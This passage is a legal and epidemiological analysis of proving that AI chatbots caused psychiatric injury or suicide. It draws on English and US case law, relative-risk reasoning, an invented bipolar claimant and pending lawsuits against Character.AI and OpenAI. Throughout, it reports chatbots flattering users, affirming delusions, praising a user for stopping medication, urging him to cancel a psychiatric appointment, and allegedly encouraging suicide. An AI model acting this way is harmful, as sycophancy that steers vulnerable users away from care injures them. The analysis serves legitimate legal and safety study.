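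English courts sometimes accept proof of a "material contribution", meaning a more than negligible one. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease after inhaling dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He won without proving that he would have stayed well if he had inhaled only the other dust. But a claimant still has to show that the exposure can contribute to the disease. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a man with Parkinson's disease blamed a solvent he had used at work. The Court of Appeal accepted that the test could apply to such an illness, but ruled against him because the evidence did not establish that the solvent causes Parkinson's. On present evidence, someone who blames a chatbot for a first psychotic episode could lose for the same reason.

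### Vulnerable claimants

Under the eggshell skull rule, a liable defendant must pay for the full injury it caused, even if the victim's existing vulnerability made the injury worse. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn set off a cancer because the tissue was already precancerous, and the employer had to pay for his death. Similarly, a chatbot company that is liable to a user with bipolar disorder must pay for a severe episode the chatbot caused, even if most users would only have lost a night's sleep.

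However, the company does not have to pay for the bipolar disorder itself. In *Hatton v Sutherland*, the workplace stress decision, the Court of Appeal told judges how to avoid overcompensating vulnerable people. They should make the employer pay only for the part of the harm that its wrongdoing caused, unless the harm is truly indivisible. They should also take account of the chance that the claimant would have broken down anyway.

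The Court of Appeal's *BAE Systems (Operations) Ltd v Konczak* (2017) explains how to divide the harm. Mrs Konczak, a secretary, had been unhappy at work for about two years, for reasons that did not make BAE legally liable. In April 2006, she cried at a meeting about moving her back to a team where she said two men had sexually harassed her. Her manager then told her that women take things more emotionally than men. She went home and never returned to work. A tribunal held that the remark was sex discrimination, and she won about £360,000 for this and other wrongs, including her dismissal. BAE wanted the award reduced because some fifteen earlier events had contributed to her breakdown.

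Lord Justice Underhill refused to divide damages according to how much each cause contributed. He held that a court can award damages for an identifiable part of someone's suffering, but it cannot find a wrongful act 30% responsible for a whole illness and award 30% of the damages. The judgment quotes an American textbook's example of two defendants who each let oil into a stream. A court may be able to determine how much each of them polluted the water, but if the oil catches fire and burns down a barn, it cannot determine which part of the barn each of them destroyed.

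The result depended on when Mrs Konczak became ill. BAE's psychiatrist thought that she already had a diagnosable disorder before the remark, in which case the tribunal could have separated the existing illness from its worsening. The tribunal preferred the other psychiatrist's view that she had been anxious but became ill only that day, so the harm was indivisible. Underhill added that a substantial discount for her vulnerability might have been justifiable, but BAE had raised that argument too late.

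Before the Court of Appeal decided *Konczak*, an employment tribunal had split responsibility for a man's psychiatric illness 70/30 between unlawful and other causes, according to *Employment Appeal Tribunal discusses divisibility of psychiatric injury*, a note from the barristers' chambers 12KBW. In *Colt Technology Services Ltd v Mr J B Brown*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal followed *Konczak* and sent the case back because the employment tribunal had divided the events instead of asking whether the man's illness was divisible.

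For Martin, the surveyor with the energy theory, the date of onset therefore affects both liability and the amount of damages. If he was well until the chatbot praised his idea, the company might have to pay for the whole episode, with a deduction for the risk from his family history, rather than only for making an existing illness worse. In *Konczak*, Lord Justice Irwin called the area between vulnerability and illness "highly debatable land". He wanted experts to use the diagnostic manuals to distinguish the two, and to estimate routinely how likely it was that something else would have made the claimant ill.

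### From relative risk to one person

Expert witnesses sometimes turn a population study into a probability for one claimant. If RR is the relative risk, the formula is:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose 100 people in a large group of non-users develop an illness, and 150 people develop it in an equally large and otherwise similar group of chatbot users. The relative risk is 1.5. About 100 of the users would have become ill anyway, so the chatbot accounts for 50 of the 150 cases, or 33%.

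| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

By this reasoning, causation becomes more likely than not when the relative risk exceeds 2. Some American judges have adopted that threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's blog post, quotes *Cook v United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder after swine flu vaccination. The judge held that claimants met their burden of proof if vaccination had more than doubled the risk. English judges have been more cautious. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an asbestos case, Lord Rodger told courts not to follow earlier guidance that doubling the risk was enough.

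Nobody can yet apply the formula to psychosis, because there is no reliable relative risk. In the American survey, daily AI users had 30% higher odds of depression. Even if AI had caused that whole difference, the formula would give at most about 23%.

A population average may also misrepresent the claimant's risk. Suppose researchers would expect 200 manic episodes in a group of people without chatbot use, 40 of them in people with bipolar disorder, and chatbots cause 50 more, all in people with bipolar disorder. The relative risk for the whole group is 1.25, which means chatbots caused 20% of the episodes. For people with bipolar disorder, the relative risk is 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25, which means chatbots caused 56%. A claimant with bipolar disorder would therefore pass the 50% threshold only if the expert used the figure for people with that disorder.

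Dawid and colleagues show that, even in a perfect study of people just like the claimant, the formula gives only the minimum probability of causation. In their invented aspirin trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it. The relative risk is 2.5 and the formula gives 60%, but the true probability that aspirin cured Ann, who took it and recovered, could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The probability is uncertain because aspirin might help some people recover and prevent others from recovering, and the trial measures only the net effect.

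This could plausibly happen with chatbots. If a companion chatbot kept 30 lonely people from becoming depressed and made 30 others depressed, the total number of cases would not change, so the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero even though the chatbot had harmed 30 people. A relative risk below 2 therefore cannot disprove a claim, although one above 2 can support it.

### When a chatbot hastens or worsens an illness

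Greenland and Robins (1988) raised a more fundamental objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. They imagined soldiers exposed to radiation from a weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The formula divides the 6 extra cases by the total of 24, which gives 25%.

That is correct if the radiation caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18. But the radiation might have brought every case forward by five years. Six men who would have fallen ill just after the 20 years ended would then fall ill just before, and the total would still be 24. The radiation would then have harmed all 24 men, and the probability of causation would be 100%. Researchers cannot tell the two situations apart from the totals, however large the study.

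The objection matters legally because courts generally treat making an injury happen sooner as causing it, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* also argues that a relative risk above 2 is unnecessary unless one makes restrictive assumptions about how the disease develops.

It applies especially when a chatbot worsens symptoms that someone already has. Suppose chatbots turn three-week manic episodes into three-month ones without causing any new episodes. A study that counts how many people become manic would find a relative risk of 1, so the formula would give a zero probability that the chatbot caused a user's injury, even for users who spent two extra months in hospital.

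Schachtman Law's defence-side post *Contra Parascandola’s Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* calls such arguments speculation unless claimants produce data on when people fell ill, and says they would still need a risk ratio above 2. Asking for timing data is fair, since researchers could compare the ages at which users and non-users first become ill. But requiring a ratio above 2 can exclude people whom the exposure harmed. In another of Greenland and Robins's examples, an exposure halves the remaining life of everyone who encounters it. The death rate exactly doubles, so the formula gives 50%, although the exposure shortened every life.

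The argument helps claimants more with proving liability than with recovering damages. If a chatbot brought on a manic episode three weeks before it would have happened anyway, it was a cause of the episode, but the damages would cover about three weeks of illness.

### How an expert assesses one patient

Without a usable relative risk, the court depends on a psychiatrist who has examined the claimant and the records. American courts call the usual method differential diagnosis or differential etiology. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) describes it as listing the scientifically plausible causes ("ruling in") and then eliminating the less likely ones ("ruling out"). An expert cannot rule in the chatbot without some evidence that chatbots can cause such an illness. The expert need not exclude every alternative but must explain why the obvious ones are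 less convincing.

Wong and colleagues warn that treating doctors rarely reason this way. Doctors identify an illness to treat it, often without deciding what triggered it. The phrase "AI-induced psychosis" in a hospital note may record only what the family said on arrival. Lawyers also ask experts to testify to a "reasonable medical certainty", a phrase that has no equivalent in medical practice. Most courts take it to mean more likely than not.

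Ruling out other causes works badly when several causes combine, as they usually do in psychiatry. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, a smoker with lung cancer who has lived for years beside a polluted road. Smoking and pollution could both have caused his cancer, so the probabilities that each was a cause can add up to more than 100%. An expert should therefore ask, for each factor, whether the person would have become as ill at the same time without it.

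The order of events can rule out a cause but seldom proves one. Green and colleagues explain that timing is persuasive when an illness normally follows an exposure quickly and the expert can exclude other causes. When the delay is long, variable or unknown, timing shows little more than that the exposure came first. Nobody knows how long it would take a chatbot to make someone psychotic, and a psychosis may develop over months. A chatbot that someone started using after becoming ill could still have made the illness worse.

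Experts also look for improvement when the exposure stops and relapse when it resumes. Doctors who suspect a drug reaction often use a questionnaire that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. Its ten questions include whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, improved when the patient stopped, returned when the patient took it again, and could have had another cause. A total score of 9 or more counts as a "definite" drug reaction, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful". Nobody has validated a version for chatbots, and the questions about placebos and blood levels don't apply to them.

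Patients who give up a chatbot usually change something else as well. The 19-year-old whose chatbot told him to skip doses also switched to long-acting injections, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections. Shah and Morrin report that the London man who became manic after taking psychedelics kept improving in his last weeks of treatment even though he had stopped his antipsychotic. The antipsychotic therefore explains his recovery less fully, but he was also avoiding psychedelics, attending therapy and staying off ChatGPT. He called the illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

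Resuming use would be a stronger test, but a doctor could not ethically ask a recovered patient to go back to a sycophantic chatbot. When patients go back on their own, the model may have changed since they stopped.

### A man with four possible causes

Gareth, an invented 33-year-old chef with bipolar disorder, is suing a chatbot company over a manic episode. His expert has put together this timeline.

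| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2022 | Two manic episodes, each within two months of stopping lithium, before he used chatbots | Hospital notes |
| 20 May | Stops taking lithium | His own account, and a prescription he never collected |
| Early June | Starts using cannabis daily instead of at weekends | His flatmate |
| 8 June | Sleep falls from seven hours a night to four | Smartwatch |
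| 11 June | Chatbot use rises from one hour a day to ten | Conversation log |
| 13 June | Tells the chatbot he has stopped lithium, and it praises him for trusting himself | Conversation log |
| 17 June | Asks whether to keep the next day's psychiatric appointment, as his sister wants. The chatbot suggests that she fears his success, and he cancels. | Conversation log and clinic records |
| 24 June | Signs a restaurant lease that costs him £18,000, using a business plan the chatbot wrote | Conversation log and contract |
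| 1 July | A hospital admits him with mania and delusions | Hospital notes |

Gareth will probably fail to prove that the chatbot caused the episode. Both of his earlier episodes came after he stopped taking lithium, and he stopped again three weeks before the long conversations began. He also began sleeping less three days before his chatbot use rose, which suggests that he was already becoming manic and that the ten-hour conversations were at first a symptom. Daily cannabis use may have contributed too, but nobody can say how much.

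He has a better claim for what happened after 17 June. A few minutes before the chatbot's reply, he had written that he supposed he would go to the appointment. His psychiatrist can explain what treatment she would have offered and how quickly it usually works. If the court accepts that he would have gone and taken the treatment, the chatbot's reply delayed his care by about two weeks while he was getting worse. Under *Konczak*, this harm is divisible because the court can separate the illness he would have had anyway from the additional weeks and severity.

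The lease is a separate loss. The company will point out that Gareth spent £6,000 on guitars when he was manic in 2022, so he might have wasted money this time anyway. He can reply that this was the first time he had a finished business plan to show a landlord.

His recovery does little to show whether the chatbot caused his mania, because on the day he was admitted to hospital he lost access to both his phone and cannabis, and his sleepless nights ended. He also went back on lithium. On Naranjo's questionnaire, he might score 2 points because the mania followed the exposure, 1 because it improved afterwards and 1 because hospital records confirm it, minus 1 for the other possible causes. A total of 3 would make the chatbot a "possible" cause. In October he started using the chatbot again for two hours a day while taking lithium, and he stayed well. That is some evidence that the chatbot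 alone was not enough to make him ill.

One different entry in the log could reverse the conclusion about onset. If the chatbot had agreed on 19 May that lithium was poisoning his creativity, and he had stopped taking it the next day, then stopping lithium would be the means by which the chatbot made him ill rather than a rival explanation.

### What a conversation log can prove

A chatbot user may have a timestamped record of every word exchanged, while most people who sue over psychological injury have to reconstruct what someone said to them months earlier. The log can show how much the person used the chatbot and when, what they disclosed, and how it replied. It can also show changes in the person's writing, such as longer messages sent at more unusual hours.

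A chat log is much weaker evidence of what the user believed than of what was said. Someone who writes "I am the chosen one" may be delusional, joking, drafting a novel or testing the chatbot. A six-hour gap may mean that the user slept or that they stayed up telling strangers about their beliefs. The log also omits family arguments, cannabis use and missed medication unless the user mentioned them. An expert therefore needs to read it alongside medical records and interview people who saw the user.

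The chat record may be incomplete. A full record would include every chat on every account, with voice conversations, uploaded files, stored memories, the user's standing instructions to the chatbot, any warnings it displayed, and the model version. Shah and Morrin had a long transcript in which their patient never asked the chatbot to be so supportive, but they acknowledge that he may have asked in a separate chat they could not see. A company would want to know, because a user who had asked for constant encouragement might share responsibility for receiving it.

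Lawyers on both sides may quote the chat log selectively. From 6,000 replies, the claimant's lawyer may pick 30 horrifying ones, and the company's lawyer may pick 40 that recommend sleep or a doctor. In American federal courts, Rule 106, the rule of completeness, lets the other side introduce the rest of a document when fairness requires it. A better safeguard is to have raters who do not know which side is paying them label a random sample of the whole log, and to read everything around the key decisions in full. The sample shows how the chatbot usually behaved, but the full reading is also needed because a single reply, such as the one on 17 June, may matter more to Gareth's claim than all the others.

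### Preserving and obtaining the log

Anyone considering a claim should export the conversations before closing the account or deleting anything. If treatment calls for deleting the chats, as it did for Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's patient, a clinician can save a copy first. OpenAI has said it normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, though a court can order a company to keep them, as one did in a 2025 copyright case.

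In American federal courts, both sides must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a party fails to do so and nobody can recover the evidence, Rule 37(e) lets the judge order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can tell the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A frightened user who deleted his chats from hospital on his sister's advice probably would not have meant to do that.

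Whoever uses a chat log as evidence also has to authenticate it, which means offering enough evidence that it is what they claim. Screenshots are weak because anyone can change the words on a web page before capturing it. An export from the account is better, especially if it matches the company's server records. A digital fingerprint, or hash, taken when the file is collected can show whether anyone has altered it since. If several people used the account, the claimant also needs evidence of who was typing.

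After a death, relatives may need a court's help to get the chat log from the company. Most American states have adopted a model law on digital property, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under it, an executor generally needs the dead person's consent to obtain the content of electronic communications, but not to obtain most other digital files. It is unclear whether chatbot conversations count as electronic communications, because the user was writing to the company's software and not to another person. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that parents had inherited their 15-year-old daughter's Facebook account and could read her messages. The same reasoning could well extend to a chatbot account. Having the log does not settle whether a suicide breaks the legal chain between a company's conduct and a death.

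A living claimant gives up a lot of privacy. By suing over a mental illness, Gareth makes his mental health an issue in the case, and the company will ask for years of conversations to look for earlier symptoms. The conversations may cover his sex life, his employer's secrets and his sister's illness. A judge can restrict the request to relevant dates and subjects, and forbid the lawyers to use the material outside the case. But the limits have to apply equally to both sides, so if Gareth wants to show that he was well in April, he can't hand over only his conversations from June.

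### Replaying the conversation

An expert can also experiment with a log by loading the conversation up to a crucial message, having the model generate a new reply, and comparing it with the original. Shah and Morrin's patient did a simple version of this after he recovered. He put the same prompt into a different model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor or other health professional.

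One new reply proves little, because a chatbot's replies are partly random. The expert should generate perhaps 100 replies to Gareth's message about his appointment. If 60 encouraged him to cancel, the original reply was typical of the model. If none did, the true rate is probably below about 3%, and the original reply was either rare or caused by something missing from the replay. She could then give the same message to a competitor's model. If that model encouraged him to cancel in only 2 of 100 replies, Gareth would have good evidence that a safer chatbot was feasible.

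The replay has to reproduce everything the original model received, including the company's hidden instructions, stored memories and settings. In a very long conversation, the software may have passed only the most recent part to the model, so an expert who loads the whole log could be including text the model did not receive at the time. If the company has retired the model, the expert may need a court order to get access to an archived copy. Tests on a newer model can show what is possible now, but not what the retired model would usually have written.

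A replay also stops being realistic after the first changed reply. If the new chatbot tells Gareth to keep his appointment, his next message in the log no longer fits, because he wrote it in answer to something else. The expert could have another model play Gareth, but its choices would not be evidence of what Gareth would have done. He might have gone to the clinic, argued until the chatbot gave in, or opened a different app. To decide which was most likely, the court would need evidence about Gareth himself, such as whether he kept appointments in 2022 when he was becoming manic and someone told him to go.

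## Legal responsibility and the lawsuits against chatbot makers

Suppose Gareth convinces a court that he would have seen his psychiatrist if the chatbot had answered differently. He has then proved an injury and its cause, but he still needs a legal reason why the company should pay. Families and users have argued several such reasons in American courts since 2024. As of early December 2026, no reported verdict had held a chatbot maker liable for a user's psychological injury or suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), published on 1 December, still treated whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible as an open question.

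### Defect, duty and foreseeability

Claimants usually rely on both negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a company can be liable however careful it was, but the claimant has to prove that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective.

California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

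The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, make this kind of argument. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Gareth could similarly argue that the company should have trained its model not to encourage users to miss psychiatric appointments. The company might reply that a model trained to always side with doctors would fail users whose doctors are wrong.

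A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning, but the claimant has to show that a warning would have made a difference. A warning about mania might not have influenced Gareth by mid-June, though his sister might have acted on it.

Harm is foreseeable if the company could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if it could not have anticipated the details. OpenAI acknowledged in spring 2025 that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns, so it could hardly call such harm unforeseeable after that. Someone who became ill in 2023 needs earlier evidence. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI knew of the risk before that acknowledgment, because it released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune (2025)).

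Finally, a later act by someone else or by the injured person, which lawyers call an intervening act, can break the causal chain between a company's wrong and the harm. The company would argue that Gareth's decision to sign the restaurant lease was such an act, and he would answer that he was manic when he signed it.

### Suicide as an intervening act

The same argument is harder to resolve after a suicide. In *Scheffer v Washington City Railroad* (1881), a man injured in a train collision became mentally ill and died by suicide eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death, because the collision was too remote a cause.

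The House of Lords reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). A machine at a car factory nearly killed Thomas Corr, a maintenance engineer. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression, and almost six years later he died by suicide. His employer admitted responsibility for the accident but not for the death. The Lords held it liable for the death too. Lord Bingham reasoned that Corr had not made a free and informed choice, because the depression that led to his death was a result of the employer's wrong.

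*Corr* would help the family of a chatbot user who was mentally healthy before the conversations and became severely depressed because of them. It would help much less if the user was already depressed and suicidal, because the family would have to prove that the chatbot made the illness materially worse. The company's duty of care would still be in dispute.

Under English law, a defendant who had a duty to prevent a suicide can be liable for it even if the person was of sound mind. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom police knew to be a suicide risk died by suicide in a cell. The Lords held that the police could not use the suicide as a defence because they had a duty to guard against it, but halved the damages because the prisoner shared responsibility for his death.

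Most American states still start from the rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's wrong and the death. They generally make exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person, such as hospitals and jails, and for defendants whose wrong caused the mental state that led to the suicide. In *Tate v Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless defendant is liable only if the carelessness left the person unable to understand what they were doing or to control the impulse to kill themselves. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the court held, the family need only prove that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

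The *Tate* test is easier to meet in some chatbot cases than in others. A user who died by suicide during a first psychotic episode may well have been unable to understand the act. If the conversation log contains weeks of calm discussion, the company will say that the user made a decision. Many psychiatrists would reply that severe depression can distort someone's judgement without making them incoherent.

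In another California case, *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. They argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty, even if they can foresee a suicide. It feared that such a duty would discourage people from offering help and others from seeking it.

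A chatbot maker can cite *Nally* against a claim that its software should have done more to help. The decision is a weaker defence to a claim that the software made things worse, because the pastors were not found to have actively encouraged suicide and did not sell a product. Characters that present themselves as therapists also invite comparison with professionals, who do owe duties to their patients. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. The deaths in the earliest lawsuits occurred before the law took effect.

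### The Garcia order

The most detailed American ruling on these questions came in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the companion app Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which the founders had left and later rejoined.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the order contains no finding that the app harmed Sewell. One allegation was that his therapist, who did not know he used Character.AI, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

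Conway dismissed the mother's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress for two reasons, neither of which concerned the severity of her distress. First, the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and everything had happened through a phone or another device. Second, even outrageous conduct would not have been enough, because it was directed at Sewell and not at his mother, who was not present.

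Conway allowed the negligence claim to proceed. In Florida, nobody is liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty, and that duty usually depends on custody. Mrs Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. But the judge applied a broader Florida rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. On the alleged facts, the defendants created such a risk by releasing the app. If other judges accept this reasoning, claimants will be able to avoid much of the traditional law on suicide and custody.

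Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products under product liability law. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), for example, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had been poisoned after relying on a mushroom guide. Conway therefore held that Character.AI was a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

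| Allegation in *Garcia* | How the order treats it |
|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design |
| Users had no way to report a problem | Design |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design |
| The company programmed characters with human mannerisms | Design |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content |

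Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes the ruling, calls this distinction illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it communicates.

Goldman's objection is strong for the characters' human mannerisms but weaker for a missing age check. The complaint describes characters that stuttered and wrote "Uhm", and users encounter those design choices only as words. Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the Constitution forbids the government to require age checks online. That argument no longer works as a general rule, because a month after the order the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

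Sycophancy is the hardest allegation to classify because it involves both design and content. OpenAI's decision to reward its model for thumbs-up ratings was a design choice, while "the chatbot told me that I was a genius" is a complaint about content. Claimants have good reason to build their cases around design features such as training, memory and the lack of limits on long sessions, but their evidence of what happened to a particular user is mostly a chat log, which is a record of content.

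### Speech and Section 230

The defendants in *Garcia* mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. The amendment protects speech from government restriction, and American courts treat an award of damages for speech as such a restriction. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

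Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had suggested that an algorithm expresses a person's view when it carries out that person's decision to exclude a message, but that it might not if the platform's owners leave it to an AI model to decide what counts as hateful. In *Garcia*, the defendants had compared their chatbot to a video game character but had not explained to Conway's satisfaction why words strung together by a language model are speech.

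Goldman finds it absurd to doubt that strings of words are speech, and thinks the court should have asked whose speech it was. He is probably right that a higher court would find some First Amendment interest in chatbot conversations, since people discuss politics, religion and literature in them. Such a finding would not end the lawsuits, because courts sometimes award damages for harm caused by speech.

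Two older California cases show where the boundary between protected speech and liability might lie. In *McCollum v CBS* (1988), an appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The First Amendment protected the songs, which Osbourne had recorded years earlier for the general public. In *Weirum v RKO General* (1975), a radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The state's Supreme Court held the station liable despite the First Amendment.

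A chatbot conversation is live, like the radio contest, and more personal than either the contest or a song, because each reply responds to what one user has just written. It resembles a song when the user asks for fiction or philosophy. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count is good evidence of what the boy was exposed to, but OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment protects a discussion of Greek ethics.

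Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Facebook is therefore usually not liable for libels its users post, though the users are. The defence is weaker for chatbots because the company's own software composes the replies. In a 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect a program that generates new content.

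The First Amendment and Section 230 defences are also in tension. A company that calls the output its own speech has a better claim to First Amendment protection, but it cannot then say that someone else provided the information, as Section 230 requires. A company can avoid saying who the speaker is by relying on the listener's rights, as Character Technologies did.

### Settlements and Character.AI's bankruptcy

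No appeal court reviewed Conway's order. In July 2025 she refused to allow an early appeal, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement with largely undisclosed terms, as the lawyer Gary Rinkerman explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

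A settled lawsuit normally ends in a dismissal, but neither the dismissal nor the settlement establishes whether the claim was valid. A company may settle because it fears losing, or because a trial would cost more and expose its internal documents. Without knowing the settlement amounts, outsiders can't tell which. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

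Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with unsettled injury claims generally have to wait alongside other unsecured creditors and may recover only a fraction of what they are owed. They can still have an ordinary federal court, rather than the bankruptcy court, decide a personal injury or wrongful death claim.

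The halt on lawsuits in bankruptcy does not usually protect other defendants, so the parts of the *Garcia* order about Google have become more important. Conway allowed claims against Google under two theories. The first is that Google is liable as a component maker, because the founders allegedly built the underlying model there. The second is that it knowingly assisted by supplying specialised computing services. Goldman worries that the first theory could make any developer liable for whatever others build with its model. Claimants also have reason to act quickly after a bankruptcy, since they may need a court order to stop a buyer or a shrinking staff from deleting conversation logs.

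### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Most of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve of them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the bank representing a murdered woman's estate opposed it. One judge now manages their preparation. The cases are not a class action, and each claimant still has to prove their own injury and its cause.

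Lawyers told the court in July that the roughly two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). The total is a better measure of how many people have found a lawyer than of how often chatbots cause harm.

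The claims share a core allegation, set out in the original petition, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence through persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. But the claimants fall into two groups that face quite different problems of proof.

| | Families of people who died | Living users |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | *Raine*, *Shamblin*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Fox* | *Brooks*, *Irwin*, *Madden*, *Hebert* |
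| Injury | Nobody disputes the death | The user must prove an illness or serious distress |
| Main dispute over cause | Whether the person's own act broke the chain | Whether the illness would have developed anyway |
| Evidence of the user's state of mind | Logs, records and other people's memories | The same, plus testimony and a psychiatric examination |

At least six of the twelve original cases concern deaths. A family can bring a wrongful death claim for its own loss, and the estate can bring a survival claim for what the dead person could have claimed. California's wrongful death damages cover lost support and companionship but not grief, so parents do not have to prove that they developed a psychiatric illness.

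At least three of the twelve cases involve living users, including Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin. Brooks became convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough after using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Irwin alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his theory of faster-than-light travel and contributed to manic episodes that required hospital treatment.

Later claims are more varied. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who runs an organisation for people recovering from harm linked to AI, is suing for product liability and emotional distress. He alleges that ChatGPT caused him months of psychological harm in 2025 and that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).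 In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, announced two more mental health claims, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, along with the Habib family's claim.

Living users avoid the rules on suicide, but they are not necessarily in a stronger position. A company can question them under oath and have its own psychiatrist examine them. Someone who has recovered and returned to work may also receive less than the cost of the experts needed to prove the case.

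### OpenAI's defences and the Soelberg ruling

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer in the *Raine* case, where it called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safety measures.

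Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts weaken the family's case on causation, but they may help it on foreseeability, because he had told ChatGPT about them. The 100 referrals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. Their value depends on what else ChatGPT wrote, because a referral offers little protection if the next reply contradicts it. The terms of use look like the weakest defence. A company that expects teenagers to ignore its terms can foresee the consequences, and a contract with a user does not automatically bind the user's family.

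Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also raised a First Amendment defence, which Joshi disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A third person's crime is a more obvious intervening act than a suicide, so a ruling for OpenAI in her case would not necessarily decide the other cases.

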